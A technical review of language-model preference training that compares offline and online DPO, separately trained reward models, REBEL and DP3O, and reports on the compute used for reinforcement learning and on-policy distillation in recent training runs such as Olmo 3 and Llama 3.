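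Calandriello and colleagues also proved that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as a policy gradient. This gradient's reward is a response's chance of beating another response from the current policy, minus the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues' online method was therefore already close to reinforcement learning, even though its loss was written for preference pairs. IPO may estimate the direction with less noise because each update uses both responses, but with enough samples the two methods would make the same update.

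## Experiments that isolate the separately trained reward model

In most online training, a separate reward model labels the newly sampled responses. When online DPO beats offline DPO, the gain may therefore come from the new responses, the reward model's labels, or both. The reward model is trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, so it has no extra information about people's preferences, but it could still help if it learns more from those comparisons than a policy does.

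### One loss, two sources of training pairs

Swamy and colleagues kept the DPO loss and changed only the pairs they applied it to. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The offline policy learned directly from these comparisons. For the online policy, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one linear layer added. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries. They trained both policies with the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$.

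GPT-4o compared the results with summaries that people had written. The win rates are averages over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

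Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO and beat it by 6.4 and 5.9 points. Offline DPO followed by online DPO took as many steps as two passes of offline DPO and beat them by 7.1 points. Extra training therefore can't explain the gap. Poor tuning of offline DPO is also an unlikely explanation, since Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning it and got much higher win rates than earlier work had.

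They also checked that online DPO wasn't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. Without using GPT-4o, they scored each policy on how well it fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. A round of online DPO improved this score too. But the improvement could have come from either part of the score, and a lower KL divergence alone would fit Song and colleagues' account, in which offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model.

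The experiment was only weakly online. To save computation, the researchers sampled all the summaries once before each round of training, so the samples became staler as the policy changed. The online pairs also differed from the human-labelled ones in three ways: a different model generated them, the reward model ranked them, and each paired the best and worst of 25 summaries, which may differ more in quality than an ordinary pair.

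### Explanations that didn't hold up

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap, including the missing KL penalty. They argued against that one because both of their policies used the same loss, and therefore the same regularisation, yet a gap remained. This argument is weaker than it seems because DPO's loss controls the policy only on the responses used in training, so the same loss can keep a policy closer to the reference policy when those responses are the policy's own.

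Another possibility was that redundant samples make the optimum easier to find, in which case adding more should raise the win rate further. The researchers generated summaries for additional posts, nearly tripling the online training set, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is evidence against the number of samples mattering. Because the extra summaries came from the same starting policy, the test doesn't show whether samples from a more recently updated policy would help.

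The advantage of online DPO evidently didn't depend on varied data, which a reward model might use better than a policy can. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues replaced them with a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the better one. With this dataset, offline DPO won 56.8% of the time, and adding a round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%.

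In the same test, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model won 58.8%, only 2.0 points more than offline DPO. Most of the original 6.4-point gap disappeared once both methods learned from summaries by the same model, so part of it may have come from who wrote the summaries. The comparison isn't clean, because GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, which favours the policy that learned directly from its labels, while the 65.2% policy benefited from new samples from an already improved model.

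The last test compared how well reward models and policies score responses. A DPO policy can score a response by its implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues also trained a version that has no reference model and scores a response by its log-probability. The table gives the likelihood that each model assigned to people's choices on held-out pairs, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
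|---|---|---|
| DPO policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy trained without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The performance ranking of the three models was the same when the researchers used them to pick the best of many sampled summaries. All three started from the same model and trained on the same comparisons. But the reward model's learning rate was ten times the policies', and its batches were half the size, so it received twice as many updates. These settings, rather than the type of model, may explain some of its lead.

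### Why judging may be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. In their maze example, a model can learn to judge routes just by seeing that people prefer those that reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn to walk the maze from comparisons of routes, it needs comparisons that determine the best direction at every point.

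For a language model, the same difference appears in what the network has to compute. Leaving the reference model aside and setting $\beta$ to 1, the optimal policy's logit for a next token $a$ after the text $s$ is, up to a constant,

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}\exp\big(r(y)\big)$$

The sum over continuations makes policies harder to represent than rewards, as Shi and colleagues also argued. Converting a reward function into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, while converting a policy into a reward function only requires taking logarithms. DPO writes the reward in terms of the policy, so it still has to learn the policy, which is the harder of the two to represent.

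Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model can need less data than a policy even when the two networks are equally large and can represent equally many functions. Their reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. In effect, reward-model training searches only the simple reward functions, and reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for one of them. DPO searches all policies, including many that are optimal only for complicated rewards.

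RLHF provably finds the policy that best fits the human data among those that are optimal for simple rewards, assuming exact optimisation and a policy network that can represent those policies. If DPO searched only those policies, it would do equally well, but nobody knows how to restrict it this way without first training a reward model. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the reward model adds no information about people's preferences, only a useful bias towards simple explanations of them.

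### Tests that could have refuted the explanation

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be good enough. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among up to 25 summaries. The larger reward models did no better, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, but the larger policy wrote better summaries. Too few training comparisons could produce the same pattern, because a large network needs enough data to use its capacity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who tested far more samples per prompt, did find that larger reward models were harder to over-optimise.

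A more demanding prediction is that the online advantage should vanish on tasks where judging an output is no easier than producing one. The researchers tested this on two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, the model had to summarise a post in two words. Choosing so few tokens requires little planning ahead, so the policy should be about as simple as the reward. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons with GPT-4o's two-word summaries. A further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points on full-length summaries.

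Other explanations also predict this result. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and leaves fewer outside the data for the policy to produce. The online method may also have had little to learn from. It sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable tokens, so many of the 25 two-word summaries were probably identical.

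The second task instead made the reward complicated by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. The reward model never saw the human summary for a new post, so to judge well it would have had to predict that summary. A model that could do this could also produce a perfect answer by writing out its prediction. Online DPO made no improvement, scoring 0.352 against offline DPO's 0.354. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so offline DPO still had room to improve.

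The ROUGE-L result is the more informative of the two. Responses were of normal length and the offline pairs came from the fine-tuned model, as in the narrow-data test where online DPO had added 8.4 points, so the main difference was the reward. Still, if online training depends on a good reward model, it should fail when the reward is nearly impossible to learn, whether or not the policy is harder to learn than the reward in ordinary cases.

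If this explanation is right, the gap should close with unlimited comparisons, because the policy could then learn everything it needs directly. In the 2025 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found that the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points. They infer that closing it on summarisation would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. But a gap that widened as data became scarcer would also have fit the explanation, so this was a weak test of it.

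### Fresh samples or a better judge

Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy matters in itself. Each side has a result that the other struggles to explain. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online training pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on most tasks even though the labels stayed the same, so good labels alone were not enough. In Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, the policy gained about six points over offline DPO from samples that were never refreshed during training, so an advantage did not require continual sampling.

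An experiment to decide between the two explanations would have to vary the separate reward model and the sampling of new responses independently. Swamy and colleagues would be right if a separate reward model closed the gap on a fixed set of responses. If new responses closed it with the policy itself scoring them, sampling would be the explanation.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, come close to running this experiment. They trained Pythia 2.8B on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In each of three rounds of their iterative DPO, the policy generated eight responses per prompt, and a judge chose the best and worst for training. The judge was either a separate preference model, trained on the original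 pairs, or the implicit reward of a policy. Their new offline method, described below, uses the separate preference model without generating responses. The figures are win rates under the true reward, averaged over comparisons with the fine-tuned model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

| | Fixed responses | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
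| Separate preference model | 68.0% | 72.7% |

Iterative DPO with a separate preference model beat offline DPO by 9.4 points. The preference model contributed 4.7 to 5.9 points, depending on whether the responses were fixed or new, and new responses contributed 3.5 to 4.7, so the two effects are nearly additive.

The split is only approximate because the offline method learned from the preference model's probabilities, while iterative DPO learned only which response won. When the researchers used probabilities in the iterative method too, it reached 74.3%, which makes the contribution of new responses look larger. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs. Even so, the result is hard to explain by new responses alone or by the reward model alone.

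### Distilling the reward model into offline training

Swamy and colleagues had written that there was no clear way to use a reward model in offline preference training. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's method, which they call DP3O, is one way to do it. They first train the preference model, then use its estimate $\hat p$ of the probability that people would prefer the labelled winner. The target probability for each pair is

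$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

The policy minimises the cross-entropy between $t$ and the preference probability given by its own implicit rewards. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha=0.5$ and the preference model gives the winner a 70% chance, the target $t$ is 0.85, and the pair's gradient falls to zero once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 1.73.

Ordinary DPO has such a stopping point only when people have given a pair conflicting labels. In DP3O, the preference model generalises from similar pairs to estimate how often people would disagree.

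Treating all labels as equally uncertain doesn't have the same effect. Two DPO variants that do this had win rates of 54.7% and 58.3%, below DPO's 63.3%. Training the policy to match the preference model's reward differences instead of its probabilities gave a win rate of 64.6%. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO.

The gains were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate was 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO, while Llama-3-8B's was 19.3% with DP3O and 18.2% with DPO. The two methods tied on MT-Bench, another test of chat quality.

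Adding errors to the labels shows what happens when the judge gets worse.

| Extra labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round, falling from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. An unreliable preference model labelled fresh samples from the policy, so each round trained the policy on more wrong labels. DP3O did better, probably because a preference model trained on noisy labels gives probabilities near one half, which have little effect on the policy in DP3O, whereas iterative DPO converts them into a definite winner and loser.

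Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that a separate reward model can learn preferences better than a policy built on the same network because its output layer is much smaller. In Pythia 1.4B, the reward model's output layer has about 2,000 parameters and gives one number per response, while the policy's has about 103 million and contributes to the implicit reward at every token. Their simplified theory assumes a finite set of $|\mathcal F|$ candidate functions. The error after $n$ comparisons is then at most about $2\log|\mathcal F|/n$, so a more flexible model, with a larger $|\mathcal F|$, may need more data.

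They tested this flexibility by assigning the training labels at random. The DPO policy's training loss fell almost to zero, while the reward model's stayed at the level of guessing. DPO had memorised the random labels, and its loss on genuine labels rose. Memorisation could plausibly explain why DPO does poorly on noisy human data. But the test ran for only three passes through the data, so it shows only that the reward model memorises more slowly. Lambert's warning about overfitting suggests that the reward model can memorise labels too.

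### Keeping the reward model without policy gradients

If the reward model accounts for much of RLHF's advantage, a developer could keep it and replace PPO with something simpler. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, propose doing this with a fixed list of candidate responses. They convert the policy's scores for the candidates into probabilities $p_i$, and use the reward model's scores $r_i$ to compute a target

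$$q_i\propto p_i\exp(\eta\, r_i/\tau)$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\tau$ the temperature. The policy then learns to match $q$. If two candidates start at 50% each, their rewards are 2 and 1, and $\eta/\tau$ is 1, the targets are 73% and 27%. This is the closed-form solution of the KL-regularised objective, restricted to the listed candidates, so the sum that is impossible over all responses has only two terms.

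On the UltraFeedback dataset, Pythia 410M ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly after training with DDO-RM and 52.4% after DPO, averaged over three runs. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test measured only how well the model ranks existing responses, and Tang and colleagues found that this has little relation to how well a model writes. Because the candidates were the pairs already in the dataset, DDO-RM resembles offline distillation more than it does PPO. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues say the most important next step is to compare DDO-RM with PPO using the same reward model.

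Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, made that comparison for a different method. REBEL samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ from the current policy $\pi_t$, scores both with the reward model, and minimises

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

If the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.2, the loss is zero when the difference in log-ratios is 0.3, which means the probability of the first response relative to the second has grown by a factor of 1.35. IPO has a similar squared loss, but its target gap is the same for every pair, whereas REBEL's depends on the difference in rewards. REBEL needs no value network or clipping.

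REBEL is still closely related to policy gradients. Gao, Chang and colleagues proved that one step of a standard least-squares method on its loss gives the natural policy gradient, which is normally impractical for large models. REBEL approximates this gradient update with ordinary gradient steps.

The comparison used Reddit summaries, again with Pythia models and GPT-4 as the judge. All the methods except offline DPO trained the policy on fresh samples scored by the same reward model.

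| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | Reward, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | Reward, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 24.9% | −0.51 | – | 28.2% | −0.38 | – |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Online DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

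PPO gained much more reward per nat of KL divergence than offline DPO, the reverse of the 2023 sentiment result. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two drifted equally far, but PPO gained 2.25 points of reward and offline DPO gained 0.61. At 2.8 billion, they gained about the same reward, but offline DPO drifted more than twice as far. This measure favours PPO because the reward model that scored the outputs was also the one PPO trained on, and offline DPO never used it. Online DPO also trained with that reward model, and PPO matched its reward with slightly less drift and a higher win rate, so using a policy gradient did not make PPO less efficient in that comparison.

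REBEL's win rate was about three points higher than PPO's at both sizes, and its reward was slightly higher, but so was its KL divergence. If PPO's reward gain grew with the square root of its divergence, as the frontier does for normally distributed rewards, PPO would have gained 2.37 and 2.84 points at REBEL's divergences. REBEL gained 2.35 and 2.82. Its higher reward is therefore about what the extra divergence would have produced, and the table gives no evidence that REBEL gets more reward than PPO at the same divergence.

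For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Gao, Chang and colleagues report 78.1% for REBEL. They take the other reinforcement learning results from earlier papers, which report 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for leave-one-out REINFORCE with four samples, so the three methods are tied. *Back to Basics* had reported 67.6% for PPO on the same task with the same size of model, so two implementations of PPO differed by ten points, far more than PPO and REBEL differ in any of these comparisons.

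An experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared the update rules more cleanly. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained DPO and the first round of REBEL on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 22.9% for the starting model, 44.9% for DPO and 48.3% for REBEL. Without the correction, DPO and REBEL were almost level at 41.6% and 41.8%, and on Arena-Hard they scored 34.0 and 34.5. Two more rounds of REBEL raised the corrected win rate to 49.7% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0. REBEL's use of the size of the reward difference may have helped a little, but most of the improvement came from training on the model's own responses as ranked by a reward model, which both methods did.

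None of these language experiments shows REBEL beating PPO with equal numbers of samples. REBEL draws two responses per prompt, while PPO usually draws one. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL did beat leave-one-out REINFORCE with two samples, by 78.1% to 74.2%, but the lower figure comes from *Back to Basics*, so the implementations differed as well as the algorithms. The closest to a fair test was on image generation, where Gao, Chang and colleagues plotted each method's progress against the number of calls to the reward function. REBEL improved faster than PPO, but the two ended at a similar level. If language models behave the same way, PPO's update uses more samples than necessary but doesn't limit the reward it eventually reaches.

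## Large training runs: what developers chose and what it cost

Companies that train large models pay for wasted GPU-hours, so their choices are some evidence of which methods are worth the money. Several publish technical reports explaining those choices, but the reports contain few controlled comparisons. A developer who finds a method that works also has little reason to keep tuning the alternatives.

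### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO in 2023 and switched to DPO a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta switched because DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. For the largest InstructGPT model, OpenAI used about 12 times as much compute for PPO as for supervised fine-tuning, according to *Large Language Models* (2026).

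Meta's version of DPO differed greatly from the basic offline method. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast with a written summary, Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, it used a reward model to select the best of several sampled responses for supervised fine-tuning, then applied DPO. The preference data came mostly from the latest batches, collected using Meta's best models from earlier rounds. The policy therefore learned from responses similar to its own, with new human judgements in every round. Meta also modified the loss, partly to stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely.

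This is decent evidence that a developer doesn't need policy gradients if it keeps collecting new human comparisons. It's weaker evidence that PPO performs worse, because Meta doesn't report PPO's scores or explain how it tuned PPO.

### Olmo 3: DPO first, then checkable rewards

The Allen Institute for AI documented its Olmo 3 models in much more detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a task and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against tests. This check replaces the reward model's score, and a policy gradient makes successful attempts more likely.

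The DPO stage used no human preferences. For each prompt, the researchers took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Training a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it with DPO on the pairs, so that it learned from the contrast between good and bad responses, raised the score to 72.9.

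The researchers also tried leaving out either DPO or RLVR. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of RLVR where it was used.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| RLVR | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

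DPO alone beat RLVR alone on average, although these scores come from a single evaluation run. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms, because DPO learned from a stronger model's responses and RLVR from the model's own attempts. RLVR could improve beyond 1,000 steps. When the institute continued its best 32-billion-parameter run for another 21 days, the score on IFBench, a harder test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

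Those 21 days on 224 GPUs come to about 113,000 GPU-hours, on top of roughly 27,000 for the original five-day run. Pretraining took about 980,000 GPU-hours. A single DPO run took at most about 1,200, which makes DPO's compute use look negligible.

But generating the DPO data also took compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports about 4.9 million GPU-hours spent generating synthetic data on a supercomputer with a different type of GPU. The total covers data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the filtering of RLVR prompts, so DPO's share is unclear. Still, offline training only moved part of the generation to before the training run. Data generated beforehand can be reused in many runs.

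Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from their RLVR objective. They say that this allows larger changes to the policy without leading to over-optimisation or instability. Their objective therefore took no account of reward per nat of drift, the measure on which PPO did so badly in 2023. Some over-optimisation still occurred when they trained only on precise instructions, with IFEval scores rising while AlpacaEval scores fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat responses scored by a language model, prevented the fall.

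### Reinforcement learning's growing share of compute

Since early 2025, reinforcement learning has grown from a small addition to the largest part of some training runs. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the GPU-hours that pretraining and reinforcement learning took for three models.

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
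| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Turing Post reports that Beam is an open-weight model from Reflection AI. Its reinforcement learning stage used more than 100 million sampled responses, compared with two million in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 runs. For Inkling 2 Small, Lambert had to guess how many GPUs the developer used for pretraining.

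Reinforcement learning itself has grown less than the ratios suggest. Inkling 2 Small used only about three times as many GPU-hours on it as DeepSeek R1. Most of the change in the ratio comes from pretraining, which took about 1/24 as many GPU-hours (on different hardware). Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to more efficient pretraining, along with "a large, unified RL run".

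Lambert also shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how all computing at Anthropic and OpenAI combined is divided. In these estimates, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

Developers wouldn't spend this much on reinforcement learning if they knew a cheaper way to get the same abilities. Their spending is good evidence that it is worth the money on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer. It isn't evidence that the method is efficient, because a wasteful method also uses a lot of compute, and reinforcement learning may be wasteful but still the best method available. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced long, "log-linear" improvement in its model MAI-Thinking-1.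 This means the model kept improving, but each equal gain required multiplying the total compute by the same factor. For example, if going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds five points, the next five points take another 90 units.

### Where the GPU-hours go

Generating responses takes up most of the time in a reinforcement learning run. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per response on average. In one typical run, the policy update took only 125 of the 1,000 seconds in each step. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the smaller one.

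Long responses make this worse. If a group of GPUs has to finish a whole batch before starting the next, most sit idle while the last few responses finish. With an average length of 14,628 tokens and a maximum of about 32,000, this waiting would have wasted up to 54% of the compute spent on generation. In a talk published by AI Engineer, the speakers describe sampling 1,280 answers to arithmetic problems. The first 99% took 40 seconds, and the last 1% took another 80.

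Better software removes much of this waste. The Olmo team started a new response whenever one finished, and sent updated parameters to the generating machines without waiting for them to finish their current responses. A response could then contain tokens from several versions of the policy. This didn't hurt accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that slightly stale samples are harmless. In a small benchmark, these and other changes raised generation speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. When the team repeated a 7-billion-parameter run with the newer software, it reached similar performance in 6 days instead of 15.

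None of this computation is specific to policy gradients. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) analyses the computation in each method. GRPO removes PPO's value network but keeps the main bottleneck, which is generating text one token at a time. DPO doesn't generate text in its training loop, so it needs about as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. Online DPO would bring the bottleneck back.

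The same bottleneck makes GPU-hours a misleading measure of how much computation reinforcement learning requires. A GPU processes all the tokens of a text in parallel during pretraining, but during generation it must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle. Ettinger and colleagues measured generation at about 1% of the GPU's peak arithmetic rate, even with the faster software, compared with 41% to 43% in pretraining.

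At those rates, an hour of pretraining performs about 40 times as much arithmetic as an hour of generation on the same GPU, though both hours cost developers the same. If Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning had consisted entirely of generation at 1%, it would have performed only a tenth as much arithmetic as pretraining, despite taking four times the GPU-hours. The real fraction is probably higher, because large runs can generate many more responses at once than the Olmo benchmark did.

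### On-policy distillation: a score for every token

In reinforcement learning with a checker, a model generates thousands of tokens and then gets feedback only on whether the answer was right. To test whether this sparse feedback makes the method slow, one can keep the fresh samples and the policy gradient but supply more detailed feedback. On-policy distillation does this with a second model, called the teacher.

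The model in training, the student, writes a response in the usual way. The teacher then reads it and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.18 and the token becomes slightly more likely. The advantage at each token, averaged over the student's own samples, is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so training brings the student closer to the teacher.

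Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model only did the arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then. An ordinary checker would have given every token in the response the same penalty.

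The method takes little compute. The teacher can score a response in a single pass, because the tokens already exist and can be processed in parallel. The student doesn't have to finish its response. Anyone whose reinforcement learning code includes a KL penalty can implement the method by replacing the reference model with the teacher.

Distillation can also have the same goal as reinforcement learning. Maximising the KL-regularised objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so a student trained to match $\pi^*$ would have the same target. But the teacher's probabilities already reflect how each token affects the final reward, whereas reinforcement learning has to estimate this from complete attempts.

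### How much compute distillation saves

The most widely quoted saving comes from Qwen3's developers. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's responses, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation.

| Further training | GPU-hours | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.6% | 55.0% |
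| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 63.3% | 74.4% |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the compute, but its teacher was a larger and stronger model, so the student had a better source of knowledge as well as more frequent feedback. The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude training the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate this result and raised a similar model's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It reports that distillation used 9 to 30 times less compute, but the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning, and the compute that fine-tuning would need to reach 70% is extrapolated. The 30-times figure includes the compute the teacher used to write the fine-tuning data.

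In a second experiment, the same lab removed the advantage of a larger teacher. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. Both runs trained an add-on of the same size. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, which the student matched in fewer than 10. The lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total, because it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches. That figure depends on how efficient the reinforcement learning settings were, so the reduction in steps is easier to interpret.

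Distillation also needed less varied data. A student trained on 5,120 sampled responses to a single mathematics problem came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. When ordinary reinforcement learning repeats one problem, the model often just memorises the answer.

With the same kind of policy gradient update and fresh samples, learning was fast once every token had its own score. This suggests that the policy gradient itself is not the source of the inefficiency, and it fits the earlier argument about bits per episode.

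Besides giving denser feedback, the teacher had already found a good way to solve the problems, and the student only had to copy it. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as spending most of its compute on search, trying strategies until one works, and distillation as a shortcut for learning a strategy that someone has already found. If the original run used 100 units of compute, copying its result took one or two more, so the total from scratch was 101 or 102. Separating the effect of denser feedback from the effect of the teacher's earlier search would require detailed feedback from a source that had not already completed the search, such as a program that checks each step of a proof.

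### Teachers that came from reinforcement learning

In 2026, many developers adopted a version of the method with several teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this version. The developers fine-tune one model, make several copies, and train each copy with reinforcement learning on a single domain, such as mathematics or code. These copies become the teachers. A student then answers prompts from every domain, and the teacher for each domain scores the student's tokens. The student can also receive an ordinary reward for the complete response, which is weighted by $\alpha$ and added to the token scores. On most domains, the student matched or beat the best teacher.

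*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the other models trained this way. Some developers do cite efficiency. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a student with twelve teachers, calls token-level feedback "far more sample-efficient than a sparse outcome reward".

More often, the stated problem is combining skills. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says it was hard to balance several domains in one reinforcement learning run for a medical model. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) says that training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order. Interconnects also mentions an organisational reason, that separate teams can build the specialists in parallel. These difficulties come from using reinforcement learning on many tasks, and they would arise even if it learned each task efficiently.

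Combining teachers can cause problems. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that, with Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, a student trained by several teachers did no better than one trained by the best single specialist. Feedback on instruction-following outweighed feedback on mathematics, and rescaling the feedback from each domain largely fixed this. Interconnects reports that NVIDIA's developers had trouble when teachers had gone through very different training from the student, probably because the student's responses were unfamiliar to the teachers.

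Distillation hasn't replaced reinforcement learning, because the specialist models used as teachers are usually trained with it. All five teachers in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, finished their training with reinforcement learning on their own domain. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 learns partly by self-distillation, which doesn't need a separate teacher. Microsoft AI trained three specialists and, instead of using token-level distillation to combine them, fine-tuned one model on their written solutions and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

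### Human preferences in recent recipes

Little of this spending goes on training against rewards learned from human comparisons. Even for the general chat prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, about a fifth of the total, the scores came from a language model acting as judge. A program that checks mathematical answers is as accurate at the end of a long run as at the start, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. The success of weeks of training against a checker therefore doesn't imply that equally long training against a reward model would be worthwhile.

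DPO has also become less common in leading recipes. In the Interconnects discussion, Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that most developers dropped it after DeepSeek R1 and made preferences part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert hypothesises that DPO mainly helps to smooth out a model that has learned from other models' responses, as Olmo 3 did, and that developers who generate most of the data with their own models have less to gain from it. He still expects DPO to be a cheap way for a new team to improve a model. In his textbook, Lambert judges that it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning but is useful because developers can test changes to their data quickly.

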